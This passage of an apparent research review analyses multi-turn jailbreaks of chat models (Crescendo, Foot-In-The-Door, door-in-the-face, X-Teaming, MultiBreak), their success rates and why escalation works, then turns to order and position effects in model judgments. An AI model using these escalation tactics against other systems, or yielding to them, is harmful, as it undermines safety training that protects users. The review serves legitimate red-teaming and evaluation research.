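*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known attack of this kind, and compared it to the foot-in-the-door effect in people. Its messages look harmless on their own and build on what the model has already written. Carried out by hand, with at most four attempts per task, the attack succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of chat system and task. *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025) takes its name from the same effect, along with its hypothesis that a model that has answered a slightly harmful prompt is more likely to answer a worse one. *Door-in-the-Face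 Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives average success rates of 84% to 94% for the Foot-In-The-Door attack and an earlier one with a similar name.

People can write such attacks too. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024) had people attack defended models over several turns. They succeeded more than 70% of the time, while automated single-turn attacks had single-digit success rates. The resulting set contains 537 conversations. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) takes the set as evidence that skilled people exploit the flow of a conversation in ways that automated single messages do not. But the attackers were human and also had more turns, so the comparison doesn't show how well the same people would have done with single-message attacks.

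*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports newer figures from 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. On GPT-4.1-mini, 74.8% or 80.4% of them succeeded on the first try, depending on which of two judge models did the scoring. The success rate for the human-written set was 40.2% or 70.1%. The gap between judges can be much larger. On a small DeepSeek model, MultiBreak's success rate was 83.3% according to one judge and 26.6% according to the other.

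These rates are a poor guide to what a typical escalation would achieve, because Song and colleagues built the set from conversations that had already worked in earlier tests. They also report that conversations were more effective than single messages, by a margin that grew with the number of turns. However, a different program wrote the single messages, so the number of turns was not the only difference.

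Recent models vary widely in their resistance to multi-turn attacks. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested X-Teaming, an attack in which several AI agents plan and adjust the conversation. With five turns, it succeeded on 80.5% of requests to Llama-3.3-70B, 46.5% to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 13.8% to GPT-5.6 Luna.

### Does earlier agreement matter?

None of these success rates shows that commitment is responsible. A better test keeps the final request fixed and changes only what comes before it. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran this test on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the models complied 47% of the time when the objectionable request came first and 83% of the time when they had just granted an easier request of the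 same kind. Each of the 18,000 conversations compared contained only one attempt at the final request, so extra attempts can't explain the 36-point rise.

This is the best evidence for commitment, but the conversations without the easier request had no earlier turn, so any previous exchange might have raised compliance. Jordan's experiment makes that unlikely. Jordan asked nine models to name the institution of a certain type that most deserved some criticism, either straight away or after a harmless factual question on the same topic. The factual question lowered compliance in all nine, by 17.8 points overall. The nine included all three models that Meincke and colleagues had tested.

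So it seems to matter what the model has agreed to. The two studies are not exactly comparable, since an opinion about an institution is much less dangerous than what Meincke and colleagues asked for. Their result could also have an explanation other than consistency. The easier request and its answer give the model one example of the assistant complying, and it may be continuing that pattern, as it does in a many-shot attack.

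Jordan's main experiment reversed the order of the requests, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique. The user first asked for something extreme, which the model usually refused, and then for something smaller. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after the larger one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. A simple tendency toward consistency would have made both models less likely to answer.

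Jordan suggests that a model stays consistent only with the specific request it refused. After declining to rank every institution and insult anyone who disagrees, it can still offer a modest opinion without contradicting itself. This explanation fits the Claude result better than the Gemini one, and Jordan also has to assume that families of models react differently to a refusal in the conversation history. Jordan also tried the technique on requests from public test sets that the models had refused. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions or code, and the technique gave no significant gain on any model.

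### Agreement or disguise

Early turns may also help by disguising the request. Russinovich and colleagues examined a three-message example in which Llama 2 70B writes a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated compliance from how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot". The estimate was 99.9% with all three messages and 17.3% without the first. It also rose as they included more sentences from the model's previous reply, even when they removed the most influential one.

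But when the last message named the word instead of referring back to it, the estimate fell below 1%, even though both earlier turns remained. If the model had become committed to helping, the earlier turns should have raised the estimate with either wording. It seems more likely that they let the user leave out the part of the request that would have triggered a refusal. This is one example on an old model, but it shows that an attack can depend heavily on its early turns without depending on commitment.

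Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found something similar inside two versions of Llama-3-8B. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless replies using the model's internal activity, then applied it to the final replies of five successful Crescendo conversations. They kept the text of each reply the same and varied only the number of earlier turns before it. The classifier generally labelled less of the reply as harmful as turns were added, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first one.

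When the researchers pasted the whole earlier conversation into a single user message, the classifier's results were nearly identical, and the attack generally still worked. The model had no earlier replies under its own label in this format, so the result counts against commitment in the human sense as the explanation. But five conversations are weak evidence, and models differ. In Liu and colleagues' tests of reckless advice, Gemini 3.1 Pro responded very differently depending on whether the text appeared as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents.

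In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the final question fixed and altered the history before it. Their attack is a role-play story in several scenes. Compliance fell when they shuffled the scenes, shortened them, dropped the early ones or inserted a refusal. A refusal lowered compliance most when it came late or replaced the first scene. Keeping the last two scenes worked less well than keeping only the last one, so more history does not always help the attacker. These drops in compliance are hard to interpret because a shuffled or shortened story also makes less sense.

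Li and colleagues also tracked a pattern of activity in Llama-3-8B that earlier research had linked to refusal. Its strength was 2.35 for the original request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. Because nearly all of the drop came with the first turn, they conclude that an attack does not have to weaken a model's refusals gradually. That turn also reworded the request and gave the model a role to play, so conversation alone does not explain the drop.

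Another test removed the conversation history, so the model received each message of the attack separately. The success rate on Llama-3-8B fell by 25.5 points. The full attack had succeeded on 94% of requests from the same test set, so the version without history apparently still succeeded on more than two-thirds of all requests.

### Extra turns as extra attempts

The repeated-attempts explanation predicts those remaining successes. In its strongest form, it holds that the conversation helps the attacker but hardly affects how the model responds. The attacker loses nothing when the model refuses, and learns which wording to avoid. Even an attacker who learns nothing benefits from trying again, because a model can refuse a message once and answer it the next time.

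MultiBreak's results show how much repetition alone raises the success rate. Song and colleagues ran the human-written conversations repeatedly with the same fixed messages, so no one could adapt them to the model's replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, 48.8% succeeded on the first try, 71.9% within five tries and 77.5% within ten. (The judge that scored these attempts agreed with human raters on about 93% of this model's answers to MultiBreak's own conversations.) If every try had an independent 48.8% chance, 96.5% would have succeeded within five. The actual figure is much lower because some conversations work almost every time and others almost never.

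Attacks with more turns may succeed more often partly because the attacker gets more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes part of the increase to what the attacker learns from the model's replies. If five independent attempts each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Real attempts are not independent, so repetition alone would probably produce a lower rate, but it could account for much of the increase.

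Repeating Crescendo also makes it more likely to succeed. When Russinovich and colleagues automated it and ran it ten times on each of 50 tasks against GPT-4, 56.2% of runs succeeded, and at least one run succeeded on 98% of the tasks. Each run already contained up to ten rounds of messages, and questions the model refused did not stay in the history.

In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that multi-turn attacks did about as well as single-turn attacks repeated several times, after allowing for what an attacker learns from refusals. This is the most important result in favour of the repeated-attempts explanation. They tested only automated attacks, however, and a skilled person might gain more from using several turns.

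Success could also be equal because two effects cancel out, since agreement in the history may help the attacker while refusals hurt. Jordan cites a study in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the model's first response was a refusal. That difference doesn't prove that the refusal lowered the success rate, because models tend to refuse the hardest requests from the start and keep refusing them. But an attacker who starts a new conversation after every refusal keeps refusals out of the history, and this may make up for losing the rest of it.

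### Attacks on an equal budget

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how far the reported success of multi-turn attacks depends on the number of attempts. They ran five attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with each attack's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then allowed at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no fresh starts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed on it. These are the success rates on GPT-5:

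| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges | Up to 10 exchanges, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |

X-Teaming, Chain of Attack and ActorBreaker can all abandon a failing approach and try another. Across the four models in the study, the tighter limit reduced their success rates by 12 to 36 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues rightly conclude that such rates partly measure how much the attacker was allowed to search.

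Crescendo and Foot-In-The-Door, which rely most directly on gradual escalation, were much less affected. Crescendo's rate changed by at most 5 points, and Foot-In-The-Door's fell by no more than 7.5. Escalation evidently doesn't need dozens of attempts, which is evidence against the strongest version of the repeated-attempts explanation. But ten exchanges still give an attacker up to ten chances. Because all five attacks use several turns, the results can't show whether ten separate messages would have worked as well.

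The change of judges mattered even more for Foot-In-The-Door, the attack most explicitly modelled on the human effect. Most of its apparent successes on GPT-5 no longer counted when three judges had to agree, and its success rate became the lowest of the five. A lenient judge probably explains much of its high average in earlier reports.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker needs many different strategies. They restarted Crescendo several times with the same general strategy, so that the messages varied by chance. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming, which tried a list of distinct strategies, took longer to reach about the same level. Repetition therefore helps even an attack that performs well on a small budget.

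### Replaying the end of an attack

Wei and colleagues approached the question from the other end, by taking attacks that had already worked and measuring how much of each one was still necessary. They deleted the attacker's earliest messages and sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. They call the shortest ending that still works the effective horizon:

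effective horizon = the smallest *k* for which (score of the last *k* messages) ≥ (original score) − ε

The score measures how fully the model complied, and ε is the largest drop in score the researchers accept. Dividing the effective horizon by the number of messages in the original attack gives a ratio. If a five-message attack still works with only its last two messages, the ratio is 0.4.

Across 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming on Llama-3.3-70B, the average ratio was 0.51, or about two and a half messages out of five. TROJail, which uses a small model trained to carry out attacks, gave similar results on Llama-3.1-8B. For two-turn attacks, the average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% of the two-turn X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail ones.

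The measured average ratio of 0.51 fits neither of two simple explanations well. The ratio would be 1 if every small agreement were necessary, and 0.2 for a five-turn attack if the last message were simply the attempt that finally worked. That average could, however, come from a mixture of attacks that need only their last message and attacks that need all five.

The experiment shows only that the model often complies with the later messages without having seen the earlier ones. The attacker may still have needed the earlier turns to learn what the model would accept and write the later messages, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. This fits well with the repeated-attempts explanation, which holds that early turns are useful mainly for what the attacker learns from them.

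Chance can also make early turns look less useful than they are. If the last message of an attack works 30% of the time by itself and 90% of the time after the full conversation, the earlier turns triple the chance of success. Yet the measure would count them as unnecessary in three replays out of ten. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating each replay, which would solve this if done many times.

The result may not carry over to Crescendo, which was not replayed. X-Teaming changes its plan as it goes and does not always escalate steadily. When the last message refers back to earlier text, as in the swear-word example, cutting the earlier turns removes part of the request.

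### An experiment to separate the explanations

Meincke and colleagues held the number of attempts fixed but tested only one earlier request, while Yang and colleagues compared whole attacks. A decisive experiment would compare whole attacks by two groups of attackers, who would get the same forbidden requests, send the same number of messages and see every reply. The model would receive the full history with each message from one group, while each message from the other group would start a new conversation. Every message in both groups would have to make sense by itself, so that the second group didn't do worse merely because the model couldn't tell what "it" referred to. Judges would score each reply without knowing which group it came from.

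If extra turns mainly provide attempts and feedback, the two groups should do about equally well. If the first group does clearly better, something in the history is helping, though not necessarily commitment. The experimenters could then take the final messages that worked and send each one many times after different histories: the real one, none at all, a harmless exchange of the same length on the same subject, and the attacker's real messages with each of the model's replies replaced by a neutral "Noted." If commitment is the cause, the real history should work better than all the others. If the "Noted." version works just as well, the attacker's own messages are providing the context that helps, and it doesn't matter whether the model agreed to anything earlier.

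## Whether the place and amount of history matter

The competing accounts differ on which parts of a history should matter most. Anchoring implies that the first turns should, while pattern-following implies that the more numerous examples should. The jury experiments suggest that the latest evidence matters most when a model gives a verdict after every fact.

Psychologists explain primacy and recency effects in people by fatigue, memory and habits of thought. In language models, another possible cause is the way the network passes information from one token to the next.

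### Why the two ends of a text stand out

Chat models are transformers, which are neural networks made of stacked layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's internal representation with a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it. Earlier tokens therefore feed into more representations than later ones, and the first token feeds into all of them.

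In a four-token text where each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the fourth token's representation after one layer is 25% each of the four tokens. The first token also makes up half of the second token's representation and a third of the third's. The second layer mixes these representations again, so the first token's share of the fourth token's representation rises to 52%, while the second, third and fourth tokens have 27%, 15% and 6%. Each further layer increases the first token's share.

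*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes early tokens as having a longer runway, meaning that their representations have more room to develop. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that deep transformers favour earlier positions.

Transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's representation past the attention step unchanged. If each layer in the example keeps half of the old representation and takes half from the mix, the four shares after two layers are 26%, 19%, 16% and 39%. The first and last positions now have the most influence, a pattern researchers call a U-shape.

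Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, did a calculation of this kind for long texts and deep networks. Influence rises steeply towards the start of the text, and the last token also has a large share. With *H* layers, the influence of the middle is on the order of 1/(*H* − 1)!, or about one in 360,000 for ten layers. Trained models do use the middle of a text, so their attention can't be as even as the calculation assumes. Still, Chowdhury found this U-shape in untrained versions of GPT-2 and Qwen2, and standard training did not remove it, though Chowdhury does not claim that it is impossible to overcome.

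The role of position encoding, which gives a transformer information about where tokens are, is less clear. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* found that encodings that favour nearby tokens partly offset the advantage of early ones. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, describe three competing influences: position encoding, the one-way flow of information and the residual connections. They find that together these often produce a U-shape. But Chowdhury's untrained models had the same U-shape with and without RoPE, a common encoding. Perhaps attention in an untrained model is so even that the encoding makes little difference.

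A chat usually starts with the developer's system message, and the user's first request also comes before the model's first reply. If the architecture makes early text more influential, the developer's instructions should gain at least as much influence as anything the model has said, so anchoring on the model's own early answers needs some further cause.

### What training adds

An untrained model can't answer questions, so its U-shape is only a starting point. *Lost in the Middle* examined how training changes the U-shape in three small models, two versions of GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, all trained from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns.

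When the task was to repeat the whole list in any order, the models recalled nearly everything but tended to start with the first words, as people do. When the task was to repeat only the last one to seven words, the models showed a recency effect. After training on both tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled the two ends of the list better than the middle, a U-shaped pattern. Llama still recalled almost everything, and the pattern appeared only in which words it recalled first.

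The second task rewarded recall of the end, which easily explains the recency effect. The primacy effect is more surprising, because the first task rewarded recall of every position equally. The researchers attribute it partly to reading text in one direction. They also found that attention sinks contribute. These are tokens, usually at the start, that receive a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. Disrupting layers that had strong sinks removed the primacy effect and worsened recall of the whole list, but hardly affected recall of the last few words. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage.

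Predicting ordinary training text probably requires both, since the next word usually depends on the last few words but sometimes on a name or fact from pages earlier. Training can apparently strengthen or weaken a model's initial bias. Llama's near-perfect recall also shows that uneven attention doesn't have to cause errors. But recalling nouns is much simpler than following a conversation, and all three models are tiny by the standards of 2026.

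### Exceptions to the U-shape

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from an earlier study of text models by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of documents, and found that the models used the first and last documents well but neglected those in between.

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost at the End*, found a different pattern in models that read both images and text. Each question came with a picture and ten passages, and the researchers moved only the passage containing the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% of one set of questions correctly when that passage came first, 32.3% when it came fifth and 28.6% when it came last. The gap between first and last was 16.5 points before rounding, and it ranged from 16 to 26 points across three models and two sets of questions. Accuracy was clearly higher with the passage last than with it in the middle in only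 one of the six combinations of model and question set.

The evidence suggests that images do not cause this bias by changing how a model reads. When the researchers removed the picture and changed nothing else, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap grew from 16.5 to 22.6 points. An earlier version of the paper claimed that images made the bias stronger, but the researchers withdrew the claim after running this control. All three models also favoured the first place over the last, by 5 to 7 points, on text-only questions from Nelson Liu's study, whereas Llama-2-7B had favoured the last place on the same task. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the model family, and there is no good reason to assume a U-shape without testing for it.

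The gap fell from 14.5 points in a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters to 10.5 points in one with 32 billion. The larger model improved on the smaller one most in the middle and last places.

Liu, Gu and colleagues also varied place and amount together. They took 240 questions for which two different passages contained the answer, and included either one or both among the ten. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

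| Place of the passages with the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
| Fifth | 37.5% |
| Last | 34.6% |
| First and fifth | 51.3% |
| First and last | 53.8% |
| Fifth and last | 41.7% |

One passage in first place worked better than two passages further down. When the first passage already contained the answer, adding a second at the end raised accuracy by only 2.9 points, a difference that could be chance. So place mattered far more than amount in this experiment. But the two passages nearly always came from the same Wikipedia article, so the second mostly repeated the first. A conversation in which every turn adds something new might give a different result.

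The first passage had an advantage even when it was the least relevant of the wrong ones. In another test, the researchers put the passage with the answer last, after nine wrong passages, with the least relevant first and the most relevant ninth. The model took a wrong answer from the first passage 73 times and from the ninth 7 times.

The architectural theory does not fit these results well, because it predicts extra influence at the very start of the text, and the first passage came after the instructions and the picture. The first passage in a list seems to have extra influence wherever the list begins. Liu, Gu and colleagues suspect this is because too many training examples have a single passage or put the best one first, but they did not test this.

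### Where a message sits in a conversation

*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) asked models to judge the safety of dialogues between other speakers, which is closer to a conversation than a set of passages in one prompt. It started with 100 harmless dialogues of three to ten turns and replaced one turn at a time with an unsafe one, varying the kind and severity of harm to make 24,000 versions. Each judge gave a safety score from 0 to 1. The study measured how far that score fell below the score for the harmless original, at the severity level the judge noticed least.

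Llama-3.1-8B, which used transcripts, was the most sensitive judge, with an overall drop of 0.457. But moving the unsafe turn from first to last changed its drop by 0.31 on average. Qwen2-Audio had a drop of only 0.229 with the same transcripts, and moving the turn changed it by just 0.03. When Qwen2-Audio also received the audio, that change rose to 0.29.

These averages don't show whether the first or the last place did better, so they can't establish primacy or recency. They also include random variation, and there were only about a dozen original dialogues of each length. Even so, the gap between Llama and text-only Qwen is large, and both models process text from left to right, so their architecture alone evidently does not determine how much place matters. The citations in Laban and Hayashi's summary task came closer to a U-shape.

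The position of a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* that models' safety training worked less well when a harmful request came before a long harmless text than when it came after, although the pattern varied by model. This finding has limited relevance to ordinary chat, where the user's newest request comes last, but it matters more to developers who place a user's request inside a longer prompt.

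### A history of yes and no

*AMEL* (accumulated message effects on LLM judgments; Temkit, 2026) is the largest experiment on the place and amount of history in conversations. Temkit asked 12 models whether code was ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each topic had 21 test items, split equally between clearly good, clearly bad and borderline.

Each model judged every item ten times with no history, then judged the same items after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and verdicts. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no" in some histories, 90% "yes" in others, and evenly split in the rest. All of them were correct, so a history of mostly rejections also contained mostly bad code or unhealthy meals. The data set has 84,088 responses.

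The average effect was small, with a Cohen's *d* (the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) of 0.17. It was 0.36 on items where the model's answers had varied most without a history, and 0.15 on items where the model had given the same answer every time. The models answered 79% of the items Temkit considered borderline consistently, so that label was a poor guide to their uncertainty. Overall, a history changed a model's usual answer in 15.3% of the combinations tested.

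Temkit concludes that models shift towards whichever verdict is more common in the history. The paper's own definition of its score points to something else:

bias score = P(target answer | history) − P(target answer | no history)

The target answer is "yes" after a mostly-yes history and "no" after the other two kinds. A positive score means that the target answer became more common. Applied to the average results, the definition gives this:

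| History | Average score | Change in the models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | about −0.11 | 11 points fewer "no", so more "yes" |
| Evenly split | about −0.10 | 10 points fewer "no", so more "yes" |
| Mostly "yes" | about +0.05 | 5 points more "yes" |

All three histories therefore made the models more likely to answer "yes". The models became more lenient after a run of rejections, but Temkit interprets the negative scores as a move towards "no". The paper also reports that negative histories have a stronger effect than positive ones. If the definition is right, rejections pushed the models further towards "yes" than approvals did.

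The formula might be misprinted, but two other results in the paper are consistent with it. Temkit measured the probability that GPT-4.1 Nano would begin its answer about code with "Yes". It was 13% with no history and rose after both mostly-yes and mostly-no histories. An appendix lists five rude or inflammatory comments that the same model rejected ten times out of ten without a history. After ten mostly negative verdicts, it accepted all five every time.

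Both checks rely mainly on one small model, so the direction is less certain for the other eleven models. The code and data are on GitHub as chutapp's *AMEL*, so anyone could recalculate the results.

The models may have been too strict at first, and a few correct verdicts in the history may have helped them adjust their threshold for answering "yes". This seems more likely than a contrast effect. "Yes" answers did rise most after histories with the fewest of them, as contrast would predict, but contrast can't explain why an evenly split history had almost as much effect as a mostly negative one.

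Another of Temkit's comparisons fits this explanation. Models moved towards the answer that Temkit had labelled correct, whether the history favoured that answer or the other one, so part of what the paper calls bias may be an improvement. The labels are weak evidence of accuracy, however, because Temkit counted every borderline item as a "yes", and five outside raters often disagreed about the code.

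Missing data add to the uncertainty. About 7% of responses contained no clear "yes" or "no", and such responses were more common without history. Depending on how one fills in the missing answers, *d* could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32. Both extremes are unlikely, but −0.03 would be almost no effect.

### The test of place

Temkit also placed five turns with mostly negative verdicts in a 50-turn history, either at the start, at the end or spread throughout. The other 45 turns were evenly balanced. This test used only GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, and only the questions about code. The average scores were −0.36 with the five turns at the start, −0.39 with them at the end and −0.38 with them spread out, which are too close to tell apart. Temkit concludes that where these turns appear doesn't matter.

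The result does not support that conclusion. On the same items, a balanced history of 50 turns with no extra negative verdicts gave −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama, an average of about −0.38. The five negative turns added nothing measurable in any position, so the experiment can't show where they have the most influence. A useful version of the experiment would need five turns that clearly change the answer when surrounded only by neutral text.

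In a later control with more neutral text, Temkit replaced the 50 balanced verdicts with 50 questions and answers about facts such as the capital of France. The score shrank to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano, which may be due to chance, and to −0.18 for Llama. So the length of the history explains little of the change in GPT-4.1 Nano's answers and less than half of the change in Llama's, and most of the change came from seeing earlier verdicts.

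### Five turns or hundreds

The finding on amount is more reliable because it holds whichever direction the answers moved. Five turns had about the same average effect as fifty, both overall and for mostly-yes and mostly-no histories separately. The effect of balanced histories grew only slightly with more turns. The main exception is Llama 3.2 3B, whose token probabilities did not level off cleanly after five turns.

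This early saturation seems to conflict with the power law for many-shot attacks, in which success kept rising over hundreds of examples. With the values used earlier to illustrate the law (C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0), going from 5 examples to 50 would raise the probability of a harmful answer from 17% to 57%. A change that large would have been obvious in Temkit's data.

The two findings are compatible if the examples gave the models different amounts to learn. In a many-shot attack, each example shows an assistant doing something that safety training discourages, so a model may need many of them before it follows the examples instead of its training. Temkit's histories contained only correct verdicts. The model already tended to judge each item on its merits, and the fiftieth correct verdict gives it no more reason to stop than the fifth. In the formula, the curve starts close to its lower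 limit, K, so it can't fall much.

The measurements also differ. The power law describes probabilities, whereas Temkit mostly counted "yes" and "no" answers over ten tries. Without a history, most items got the same answer every time, so these counts could easily miss a slow drift on them.

Filling the history with wrong verdicts, which Temkit did not try, could test this explanation. If it is right, fifty approvals of obviously dangerous code should move a model much further than five, because each approval is more evidence that the usual standard no longer applies. If five and fifty still had the same effect, the power law would probably be specific to certain tasks or models.

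Early saturation is consistent with both anchoring and pattern-following. Turns six to fifty added little, as anchoring predicts, but a model that quickly learns a simple pattern would behave the same way. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing the effect of 25 lenient verdicts followed by 25 strict ones with that of the opposite order. The first half should have more influence on an anchored model, while a model that only counts examples should respond equally to both orders.

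Adding turns may even reduce an effect. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *A Simple Adaptive Past-Tense Attack for Jailbreaking Multimodal*, tested image generators for ten turns after they first complied with a harmful request. The severity of their output, as scored by another model, peaked around the sixth turn and then fell. The requests also changed from turn to turn, so the amount of history may not have caused the fall. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave bad advice less often with more examples, but the kind of task was different and the decline began at a different point. There is no good reason to treat the sixth turn as especially dangerous for chat models in general.

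## Human order effects tested on language models

Researchers have tested directly whether language models share human order effects by giving them the experiments that revealed those effects in people. Most of these researchers used ordinary questions of judgment, not requests that a model should refuse.

### Asch's lists of traits

Hämäläinen built 200 pairs of job candidates from Asch's list of adjectives. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, three good and three bad, but one description began with the good traits and the other with the bad. In January 2025, three models chose which candidate to interview. In a second experiment, they rated each candidate separately on a scale from 1 to 5.

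| Model | Chose good-first | Chose bad-first | Rated good-first higher | Rated bad-first higher | Equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31% | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | refused | refused | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

Like Asch's subjects, GPT-4o showed primacy in its choices. But when the models rated candidates separately, all three tended to favour the one whose good traits came last, which is recency. The separate ratings are closer to Asch's experiment, because each of his subjects heard only one list.

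Hämäläinen suggests that models trained to predict the next token may give more weight to nearby text. That could explain the ratings but not GPT-4o's choices. The model favoured opposite ends of the same descriptions in the two tasks, so it has no fixed preference for early or late information.

### Reordered answers

Survey research predicts that people reading a list of options will favour the first. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) gave models questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. Every model favoured the last option instead, some much more than others. Larger models were generally less sensitive to changes in the prompt.

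The older study *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models a US census survey and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. Models tended to favour the letter A, which usually marks the first option, so a bias towards the letter can be mistaken for a primacy effect. Randomising the order removed the bias, but the answers were then spread almost evenly over the options, with little sign of an underlying opinion.

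The effects can also be much larger than in people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half the responses from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gallup's telephone respondents shifted by about two percentage points on average, although the two measures are not strictly comparable.

### Reordered questions

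In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) asked a model survey questions in separate turns, leaving its first answer in the history. The study started from a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. In that poll, 50% of respondents called Clinton honest when his question came first, and 57% did when it came second. For Gore, the figure was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second.

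Human answers to such pairs also follow a less obvious rule. The share of people who answer the two questions differently is about the same in both orders, 22.1% and 22.5% in the Gallup poll. Kang measures any departure from this as

*q* = P(answers differ | question A first) − P(answers differ | question B first)

Earlier researchers found *q* close to zero across 72 data sets, most of them from national surveys. They named the rule the QQ (quantum question) equality after a theory of judgment that uses mathematics from quantum physics, but checking the rule doesn't require accepting the theory.

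Kang tested 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from old surveys, on the small model Qwen3-4B. The human rule failed in 13 pairs, where *q* was more than 0.02 away from zero. Across the ten pairs from old surveys, Kang's figures imply that moving a question from first to second changed the share giving a particular answer by about 24 percentage points on average, though three pairs barely changed.

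These results are weaker evidence about the model's opinions than they seem. Kang calculated each share from the probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers, and in 17 of the 18 pairs most of those probabilities were above 99% or below 1%. A poll result of 50% combines the answers of many people who disagree, whereas this one model was nearly always certain of its answer but sometimes certain of the opposite one. Changing which letter stood for which answer changed the verdict on the QQ equality in four of the 13 pairs that used letters.

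For one pair of questions, the model gave both the same answer every time. When question A came first, it said yes to both 38.7% of the time and no to both otherwise. When B came first, it always said no to both. Support was therefore higher on the less popular question when it came second, and lower on the more popular one, as with Clinton and Gore. This pattern looks like evenhandedness, but the model may just have been repeating its first answer.

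Kang's algebra shows why the direction of the shift can't settle this. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Then

P(yes to B when second) = *r* × P(yes to A when first) + (1 − *r*) × P(yes to B when first)

If respondents repeat their answer about A when asked about B, support for B rises when A is more popular and falls when A is less popular. Evenhandedness predicts the same thing. Repetition explains the effect poorly in people, because the size of the shift has almost no relation to the gap in popularity (a correlation of 0.04). Nobody has checked this in enough models to rule out repetition there.

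Other studies suggest that sensitivity to question order varies by model. *CAPE* (2025) reordered the questions in a personality test, a change that has little effect on people. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when questions about the same trait were grouped. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude gave substantially different probabilities depending on whether they estimated the strength of the evidence before or after stating their beliefs.

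Question order can change individual answers without changing a survey's overall conclusions. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared fixed and random question order in a simulated survey of media habits. Some items moved by as much as the panel's typical error, but the average error fell only from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points, and the panel still overestimated and underestimated the same habits.

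Models also differ from people in acquiescence, the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models answering in English leaned towards "no", even when "no" meant agreement, but showed no clear pattern in German or Polish. This matters for studies of question order, although it is not itself an order effect, because a model that starts with "no" and repeats that answer will produce a different bias from a person who starts with "yes".

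### Ratings, prices and first conditions

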